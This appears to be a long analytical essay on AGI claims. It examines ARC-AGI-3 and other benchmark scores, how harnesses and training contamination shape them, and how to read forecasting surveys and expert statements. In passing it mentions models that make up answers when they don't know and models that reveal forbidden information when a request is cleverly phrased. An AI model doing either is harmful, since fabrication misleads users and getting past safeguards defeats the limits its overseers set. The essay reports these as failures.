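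The harness stores what the model has worked out and contains no knowledge of the games, so it didn't solve them, although the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* suggests that it did. Other harnesses do contain such knowledge. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on other games. With one from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. People had put a strategy into that harness, and it didn't transfer. Chollet makes the same distinction. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

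The harness matters when comparing models. Many outlets set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web admits its own launch coverage did too. Sol scored 7.8% under the official harness, so the comparable score for Astra is 62.7%, which is still eight times as high.

Astra also needed less trial and error than people. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, which comes from easier games. If that estimate is roughly right, Astra beat the average tester under both harnesses.

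People were far cheaper, though. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game over 55 games, roughly twenty times as much as a person who finishes. A system that cost that much more than a person to do a job would not meet a definition of AGI with a cost limit, such as LEAP's, even with a perfect score.

Efficiency also doesn't show that Astra reasons as people do. A model can take the same number of actions as a person without forming the same idea of the game, and *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that such comparisons don't test whether the model's reasoning would change appropriately if the evidence changed. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Its games have fixed rules and a definite end, so they are much better defined than most real problems.

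The result also holds for newer models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. The list doesn't name the harness, but it gives 99.95% for GPT-6, so it evidently uses the more favourable one for that model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2% for Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra under the Standard harness. Fable leads under the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 leads in ARC Prize's list, so even which model scores highest depends on the harness.

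The choice of model matters even more. On the same list, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 0.17%. Astra had learned nearly all of the games six weeks earlier, but someone who tried one of these models in October would have concluded that AI couldn't learn new games.

### Practice, luck and late corrections

High scores can also mislead, because a model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Keeping a test private prevents this kind of memorising, but it can't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its first two benchmarks, intentionally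 or not. While solving one of the puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that green was 3 and magenta was 6. Those are ARC's codes for the colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes.

Practice may also explain part of the progress on ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record, and the ARC Prize team credited better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first leading model whose developers could have seen the format beforehand. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training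 on similar games, though he can't tell from his test what Anthropic trained on. The same doubt applies to every later model, including Astra, so a high score in September is somewhat weaker evidence of learning from scratch than it would have been in March.

A model can also be right for the wrong reason. Mitchell cites a 2018 system that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to one. Its test accuracy would have been a poor guide to its accuracy in a clinic where nobody used rulers.

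A model's test result can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 0.2% chance of succeeding all five times. Counting any success is suitable when a computer can check every answer and discard the bad ones. Requiring every attempt to succeed is more relevant for work like a tax return that nobody else will check.

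Published figures also change. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five altered figures. The hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a competitor, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspect that companies rerun tests under different conditions until the number improves. Not every change to the post favoured Astra. Still, because a competitor's published score can move by about ten points in a day, a three-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

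### Mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of math problems from undergraduate to research level. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. Very few people could solve even one of these Tier 4 problems, so hard mathematics is no longer a good example of what AI can't do.

FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can check, whereas in research a mathematician has to prove that something is true. A long proof can look convincing but contain a false step, so others have to check it. Either experts read it line by line, or someone translates it into a formal language such as Lean so that a program can verify each step. Even then, people have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they wanted to prove.

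Companies have announced several such proofs. In July 2026 OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about whether loops in a network can cover every link exactly twice. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's review of the year cites two more: an OpenAI proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

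The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and a correct proof would be an extraordinary result. But Faisal doesn't say who has checked either proof, and a mention by an organisation that runs puzzle competitions doesn't verify them. Alpöge also worked with the model, so even if a proof were correct, we wouldn't know how much of it Claude could have found alone. It's reasonable to treat both proofs as unverified claims for now, though the Tier 4 result doesn't depend on them.

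### Using a computer and doing office work

OpenAI calls Astra the world's best model for using a computer. Its July post gives informal evidence about the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished Pokémon FireRed working only from screen images. Sol also beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers software development among other things, Astra scored 57.9%, compared with 37.3% for Sol.

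Scores on long tasks depend on whether unfinished tasks get partial credit. Suppose booking a trip takes ten steps and a model always gets nine of them right. It scores 90% if each step counts and zero if only finished bookings count. Partial credit is better for tracking progress because it shows improvement before a model can finish the task. Someone who wants to hand over the whole job needs the score for finished bookings, because one missing step, such as the return flight, can make the rest much less useful.

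Much of the newest evidence on office work uses partial credit or comes from the companies themselves. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results from November. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on the partial-credit measure, at about a twentieth of the estimated cost. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks but Fable's covers only 113, which weakens the comparison. The leaderboard excluded the other nine because a fallback model had taken over on them.

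AA-AnalystAgent tests models with questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would have a 91% chance of answering a question correctly on a single attempt. More likely, it answers some questions correctly every time and others only sometimes. An employer who can't tell which questions it answers reliably has to check every answer.

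On the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, any piece of work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. That doesn't show how often Astra passed, and a pass rate just above 10% would mean something very different to a law firm than one just above 80%.

GDPval, OpenAI's own measure of economically valuable work, has a similar problem. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that GDPval was missing from the launch materials, although OpenAI defines AGI in terms of such work and its president, Greg Brockman, was announcing the AGI era. In November OpenAI reported a gain of 6.2 percentage points on GDPval v2, an internal successor with projects in consulting, finance and design. The gain is evidence of improvement, but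 outsiders can't repeat the test, and the gain alone doesn't show whether the model performs better or worse than a human professional.

Independent tests of GPT-6 Astra gave mixed results. The Next Web reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found an improvement of about 80 Elo points on long knowledge-work tasks and a drop of roughly the same size on a benchmark of economically weighted tasks. In the head-to-head comparisons behind Elo scores, an 80-point gap means the stronger side wins about 61% of the time. Astra also got worse at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. It scored 61 on the company's overall index at the time, the same as the model it replaced. Its ARC-AGI-3 results alone would have suggested a large improvement everywhere.

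These results justify calling office work partly matched, because models can do many assignments to a useful standard but not yet reliably enough for their work to go unchecked. Mitchell also objects that comparisons with professionals use benchmarks instead of long assessments in real workplaces, where instructions are often incomplete and a colleague may change the goal halfway through.

### Research, memory and physical work

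Researchers have to choose questions worth asking and notice when they have chosen the wrong one, as well as solve precisely stated problems. In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation argued that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check their answers. It cited a system that the physicist Steve Hsu described in late 2025, which had found a new result in quantum physics. The foundation also said that AI capable of paradigm-shifting innovation was "still well outside our reach".

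The later proofs, if correct, fit the first half of this argument well, since a mathematical conjecture is about as precise as a problem can be. They are weaker evidence about choosing questions and inventing concepts, because people had posed the problems long before. ARC Prize plans a fourth benchmark for early 2027, according to Faisal, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Until researchers have a good test, claims that AI can or can't do open-ended research rest largely on expert judgment.

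ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a session, which is easy to confuse with learning on the job. Astra works out the rules of a game on level 1 and uses them on level 5, but playing doesn't change the model itself. If it starts the same game the next day with no record of the first session, it will have to learn the rules again. An employee who is corrected about an invoice is expected to remember the correction the next day, not just understand it quickly each time.

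Software can store the correction outside the model. Sol's improvement from 13.3% to 38.3% shows how much good storage helps even within a single game. One of the winning entries in ARC Prize's 2026 competition went further, keeping a record of everything a model had seen and done and letting the model search it with code. It is less clear that notes can replace what people gain from years of practice, because much of an experienced nurse's or mechanic's skill never gets written down.

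The evidence that models lack long-term memory is also getting old. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage dates from October 2025 and Hassabis's list of gaps from April 2026, both before Astra. Researchers could ask a current model the film question from Hendrycks and colleagues twice, once with the product's saved memory on and once with it off, to separate what the model retains from what the software stores.

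None of these tests involve physical work. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to wait for each move, and the office benchmarks take place on a screen, so full marks on all of them would not show whether a machine can rewire a house. The main evidence on physical work is still the absence of domestic robots, which LeCun points to. That absence supports the claim that machines can't do general physical work, but not that they can do none. A robot arm can weld the same joint all day, which is much easier than making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

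### Jagged capability

Astra can do research-level mathematics but got worse at banking support. Researchers call systems like this jagged because they outperform experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. Mitchell warns in The Yale Review that, as with IQ tests, a model's success at one task is a poor guide to its success at similar ones.

Mitchell's best example is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many does he have? The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. In 2025, all the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like the kiwis' size than on the original versions. Mitchell also mentions models that answer a question correctly in one wording and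 fail in another, that confidently summarise books that don't exist, and that reveal forbidden information when a user phrases the request cleverly.

She thinks the cause is that the models learn mainly by predicting text, while people act on the world, have a stake in what happens and look for information they lack. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, focuses more on the result, saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The ARC Prize Foundation finds the word "jagged" imprecise and explains more specifically that models reason well where they have both knowledge and exact feedback from training.

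The foundation's explanation is useful because it predicts where the gaps will be. Models are very good at mathematics and programming, which provide exact feedback, while judging whether an anxious customer is satisfied provides much less. But a lack of feedback can't explain every gap, because Astra got worse at scientific Python, where a computer can run the code and check the result.

Some of the failures on Mitchell's list have become less common but haven't disappeared. Artificial Analysis measures how often, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. This hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% with Astra, so Astra still makes up an answer about half the time when it doesn't know one. OpenAI's own figure of 4.2% comes from a different, internal test and can't be compared with this one. Reuel and Hardy complain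 that the company published barely any details about that test, not even the number of questions.

Models also continued to struggle with unfamiliar variations until at least July 2026, when Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on one of Ning's games. The kiwi result is weaker evidence about current systems because it concerns models from 2025 or earlier. Citing it as a current failure would first require repeating the test on GPT-6.2 or Fable 5.2, which would take an afternoon.

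An AI system's strengths and weaknesses can change while its abilities remain uneven. Muse Spark Open scored 89% on the original ARC puzzles in October 2026 and less than half a percent on ARC-AGI-3, although most people would think of both as puzzles. The leading models have closed that gap. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the new institute said systems still failed at some basic tasks and that it expected those gaps to close soon. The test results agree with the institute's observation about basic tasks, but its expectation about how soon the gaps will close is a forecast.

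### Which functions AI has matched

In the table, "matched" means at least one model does at least as well as a skilled or typical person on the test named. "Partly matched" means models succeed at only some of the work or don't succeed reliably, and "lacking" means there is no good evidence that they can do it. The ratings are judgments, and the oldest evidence is the most likely to be out of date.

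| Function | Rating | Main evidence | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules of a new puzzle game | Matched | Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, with its reasoning preserved (ARC Prize) | September 2026 |
| Hard mathematics with checkable answers | Matched | Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (ASCII.jp) | September 2026 |
| Proving new theorems | Partly matched | Companies and mathematicians have announced major proofs, but independent confirmation matters more than the announcement (Faisal) | July to December 2026 |
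| Using a computer | Partly matched | GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from the screen images alone, by the company's own account (OpenAI) | July 2026 |
| Office and legal work | Partly matched | GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of analyst questions right on all five attempts (IBTimes UK) | November 2026 |
| Admitting that it doesn't know | Partly matched | Astra gave a wrong answer to 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly (The Next Web) | September 2026 |
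| Choosing research questions and inventing new concepts | Lacking | Expert judgment; a benchmark for new ideas is still in development (ARC Prize Foundation, Faisal) | April and December 2026 |
| Learning a job over weeks and remembering it | Lacking in the model itself; software can store notes | GPT-5's zero for memory storage, and Hassabis's list of gaps | October 2025 and April 2026 |
| General physical work | Lacking | No domestic robots that can do ordinary housework | 2026 |

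## Reading surveys and stated dates

Most of the dates people quote for AGI come from surveys of researchers, panels of forecasters, or interviews with the heads of AI companies. These dates are hard to use without knowing who answered, when, what milestone they had in mind, what they assumed and how much they disagreed. For example, the headline that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2042 comes from a December 2024 survey of researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues. The year is their median estimate for when machines will beat people at every task, assuming that nothing disrupts science. When the same survey asked about occupations instead of tasks, the median was 2098.

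### Four surveys of AI researchers

The 2042 figure comes from AI Impacts, a research project headed by Katja Grace, which has surveyed researchers who publish at top AI venues four times since 2016. The surveys' main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable.

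| Answers collected | Respondents | Median year for HLMI | Median year for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2116 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The numbers of respondents are from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the December 2024 medians are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It gives a 2023 median for HLMI 13 years earlier than the 2022 median, which implies 2060 for 2022, though Portfolio gives 2059. The 2016 figure for occupations is the least exact. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median answer of 100 years, or about 2116.

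Researchers' median forecast put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by December 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers are responding to real progress or repeating an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. Habit alone would move the predicted date a year later every year, but the date has moved earlier. Still, the last two medians, 24 and 18 years away, are both within the habitual range, so habit may have influenced them.

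Part of the drop between 2022 and 2023 may come from a change in who answered. AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023, as Grace explains in its *FAQ*. The 2024 survey used the same six, so the five-year drop after 2023 is less likely to come from such a change.

In 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. A low response rate distorts the results most when the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To limit this, Grace's team pays respondents and keeps the invitation vague. In 2023 the team described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

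The team's checks on the 2023 survey still found some imbalance in who responded. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected HLMI earlier than the others did. The survey probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws from. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that in 25 interviews, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading labs. Both imbalances suggest that a more representative sample would give a somewhat earlier median, though it's unclear by how much.

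AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026, during a run of alarming news about AI, so readers could easily mistake them for a reaction to that news. The respondents had answered 21 months earlier, before GPT-5 came out.

A newer but small survey used a looser definition of AGI. Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Under that definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected AGI between 2029 and 2031, at least a decade before the AI Impacts median.

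That difference doesn't show that researchers have changed their minds, because "a wide range" of tasks is much less than "every task". Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 researchers at random, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Two-thirds of respondents said AGI was here or less than about five years away, and 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have said both, which is an odd combination.

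### Every task and every occupation

Different people answered the questions that produced the dates 2042 and 2098, so the gap does not show researchers contradicting themselves, as people sometimes claim. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the survey asks some participants about HLMI and others about the full automation of labor. It assigns them at random, so the two groups should hold much the same views, and the 56-year gap must come mainly from the difference between the questions.

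The gap is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than HLMI.

The effect also appears in forecasts for a single job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2023 the median researcher gave a 25% chance of HLMI by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and 10% by 2043. A machine able to do every task could also do AI research, so the chance of AI doing that job should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI.

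80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may imagine a world in which AI is better at everything but people still work in a few jobs, for example as priests. Those respondents would be answering a different question, because the survey asks whether occupations could be automated, and a parish may prefer a human priest whatever machines can do. Some respondents may also have been thinking about how long employers would take to adopt the technology, but adoption alone would have to be extremely slow to account for 56 years. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs.

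The phrase "all occupations" may also make people think of the hardest job they can, such as surgeon or nursery teacher, while "every task" stays abstract. 80,000 Hours also considers the possibility that respondents didn't think carefully about the questions. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey say the reason for the gap is unclear, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

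If the later date mostly reflects law, custom and a preference for human workers, the HLMI date is the better estimate of when AI will be capable enough. If it reflects what people realise when they imagine actual jobs, the HLMI date is too early. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, so anyone who quotes 2042 should also quote 2098.

A second difference in wording is that some respondents give the year in which a milestone's chance of happening reaches a stated percentage, while others give the chance that it happens by a stated year. AI Impacts includes both versions because earlier surveys had shown that such wording choices affect the answers.

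Turning the answers into a median also takes judgment. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes fitting a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. Many curves pass through the same three points, and analysts can combine respondents' curves in more than one way. Suppose three researchers give chances of 5%, 20% and 95% that a milestone will arrive by 2045. The average is 40% and the median is 20%, so two analysts could report quite different results from the same answers.

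In a reanalysis of the 2023 survey that combined the questions about tasks and occupations, the median researcher gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. Because they disagreed so widely, the median is a poor guide to what any particular researcher believes.

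All of these dates are conditional too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives its forecasts on the condition that "science continues undisrupted". A world war would presumably violate that condition. It is less clear whether a deliberate slowdown of AI would, and respondents may not all have treated it the same way.

### What the expert panel forecast

LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and asked it about AGI in the eighth round of questions, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

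The panel's demanding standard for AGI covered every mainly non-physical occupation. In each one, a commercially available system would have to beat the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. A footnote in the same article describes the milestone as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person alive is considerably harder than beating the 90th percentile, so a reader who saw only the footnote would misjudge what the panel had forecast.

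The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would come before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption. The overall chance of AGI by a given year is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8, so the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, though the date is easy to misread as meaning 50%.

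| Year | Chance by then if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$. That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so if the chance rises steadily between those years, the experts' overall median is about 2057. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance by 2047.

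Even this is approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. In a hypothetical panel of three, the first person is certain that AGI will come before 2100 but gives only a 10% chance that it will come by 2050. The second gives an 80% chance that it will come before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will come by 2050. The third, who thinks AGI will come soon if at all, answers the same two questions with 20% and 90%. The panel's medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the three people's own chances of AGI by 2050 are 10%, 40% and 18%, so the median is 18%. The real panel is much larger, and the product of its medians may be closer to its median forecast, but possibly nobody on it holds the forecast in the table.

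Scott Alexander's forecast on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, is one person's probability distribution. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Because these numbers come from one set of beliefs, a reader can subtract them to get a 25% chance that AGI arrives between the end of 2027 and the end of 2034. Unlike a panel's median, the forecast also comes with a single set of reasons. Alexander says that AI that speeds up its own development would bring the date forward, while a shortage of computing power around 2028 or a lasting problem with memory would delay it.

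### Forecasting what other forecasters will say

The LEAP question asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI existed. This gives a practical way to settle the question, but it also means that panelists had to predict their colleagues' judgments as well as the technology. Someone who expected AI to meet the definition in 2045 but thought the panel would argue until 2048 should have answered 2048. A delay of a few years is plausible, given how long people have already argued over whether current models are AGI. The panel could also agree too early if members relied on an impression of the systems without checking every occupation.

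An earlier LEAP question described several scenarios for 2030, including one with rapid AI progress, and asked what share of LEAP panelists would say that the world most resembled each one. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would happen, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeats that interpretation. According to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, critics including the blogger titotal objected, and the institute changed the report to match the original question.

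The same answer can reflect very different forecasts under the two readings. One panelist might expect 2030 to be so ambiguous that exactly 23% of colleagues choose the rapid scenario. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so obvious that everyone chooses it, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both would answer 23%, but the first sees no chance of a majority choosing the rapid scenario, while the second sees a 23% chance. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability of a majority, not the size of the group.

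LEAP also asked experts to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040, using a scale Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average, they gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that many experts expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

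The experts also disagree with one another. In earlier LEAP results that Wladawsky-Berger describes, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%.

The institute surveys the panel every month, but these AGI forecasts predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The experts' views have changed, though not by much so far. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, their average rating of AI's expected importance rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

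### Metaculus and the 2022 tournament

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Its two well-known questions about general AI each require a single system to meet four conditions.

For the "weakly general" question, the system must pass a text-based Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the maths section of the SAT and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a limited amount of play. For the harder question, about the first general AI system, it must pass a longer Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a model car from a kit, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews.

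On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed a median of August 2028 for the weak question and October 2032 for the harder one. Most of the conditions are fixed tests, and a system could pass all of them without being able to hold down a job. 80,000 Hours points out that even the harder question requires neither long stretches of independent work nor original scientific ideas.

The harder question can also be too strict. If AI could do all office work but robots still couldn't handle the smaller parts of the model car, the question would stay open even as AI replaced most accountants. Its median date depends partly on progress in robotics, which is irrelevant to a definition limited to cognitive work. The two faults shift the median in opposite directions, and there's no reason to expect them to cancel out.

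The median forecast for the harder question was 50 years away as recently as 2020. By February 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Both dates were two years later than those they had given a year before, and GPT-5 was released in between. 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI, which may make their dates earlier than those of equally skilled forecasters with other interests.

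In a 2022 forecasting tournament, held before ChatGPT came out, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the same definition as the harder Metaculus question. In 2023 Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters, gave about a 28% chance by 2030 under the same definition. Its members had followed AI much more closely than the superforecasters, but they were also more likely to have joined because they thought AI was important.

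One question in the tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Participants wrote out their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that on this question the spread of the superforecasters' median estimates shrank by 42%, while the spread among the domain experts roughly tripled, even though both groups considered the same arguments. The superforecasters may have converged because they found the best answer, or only because they gave more weight to one another's views.

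### What individuals have said

Individuals' predicted dates get more attention than any survey. The table lists the newest available statement from each of seven prominent people, with the predicted year if they gave one. Several of the statements are secondhand.

| Person | Date or position | Milestone | Source | Interest at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 65% by 2028 (November 2026) | Minimal AGI | Inc. Россия | Co-founder of DeepMind |
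| Demis Hassabis | Two to three years (October 2026) | All human cognitive abilities | Wall Street Journal profile, via Kanchwala | Head of Google DeepMind |
| Dario Amodei | Two to three years (January 2025) | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | Remarks at Davos, via Kanchwala | Head of Anthropic |
| Sam Altman | No year; AGI is not a single moment (2024) | AGI in general | Interview, via Scientific American | Head of OpenAI |
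| Andrej Karpathy | About a decade (2025) | AGI | Podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel | Co-founder of OpenAI, since departed |
| Yann LeCun | No year; LLMs alone will never get there | Human-level intelligence | Public statements | Founder of a company building an alternative to LLMs |
| Gary Marcus | No year; AGI has not arrived (2026) | Flexible, reliable general intelligence | Article with Quattrociocchi and Capraro | Reputation as a critic of LLMs |

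A forecast of "two to three years" starts on the day the person said it. Amodei and Hassabis both used this wording, but Amodei's window runs from January 2027 to January 2028 and Hassabis's from October 2028 to October 2029. "By 2028" is also ambiguous because it could mean by the start or the end of the year, which is a large difference for a forecast this short.

The milestones differ just as much. Legg's minimal AGI requires much less than Hassabis's definition, so one would expect Legg's date to be earlier even if the two agreed completely about the technology. It is unclear whether Amodei's "almost all tasks" includes physical ones. LeCun and Marcus gave no year, so their statements can't be placed on a timeline.

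Secondhand reports make it hard to follow a person's forecast over time. Kanchwala notes that the Wall Street Journal put Hassabis's forecast from earlier in 2026 at three to five years, while other outlets reported longer ranges from his appearances at Davos and in New Delhi. He has clearly moved his date closer, telling the Journal "I'm updating nearer and nearer", but the size of the move depends on which report is used as the starting point.

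### Inside knowledge and motive

According to Wladawsky-Berger, the heads of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predicted that human-level AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029, much sooner than the LEAP experts expected. 80,000 Hours argues that the company heads' views deserve some weight because they have seen models that nobody outside their companies has, and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though somewhat too optimistic. They are also a group selected for enthusiasm, since someone who expected AGI in 2090 would be unlikely to found a company to build it, and they have work to promote and money to raise.

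Inside knowledge is most useful for predicting the near future. A company may have a model for months before releasing it, which gives its head an advantage in predicting what customers will have next year. The advantage is smaller for forecasts of two to three years and smaller still for later ones, since an unreleased model is only weak evidence about systems three generations later.

A commercial motive can explain an early date better than it can explain a change in the date. Hassabis already ran Google DeepMind when he gave his longer estimate in December 2025, and he had much the same reasons to sound optimistic then, so some of the change since probably reflects what he has seen. Competition may also have contributed, because a cautious date is a bigger disadvantage when rivals are promising investors an earlier one.

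Motives can be hard to judge even when a statement seems to go against the speaker's interest. In September 2026, DeepMind's Legg rejected claims that AGI had arrived. The denial is more credible because DeepMind might have gained from saying AGI was here. But OpenAI's president had just announced the "AGI era", so DeepMind also had a reason to deny that a competitor had got there first.

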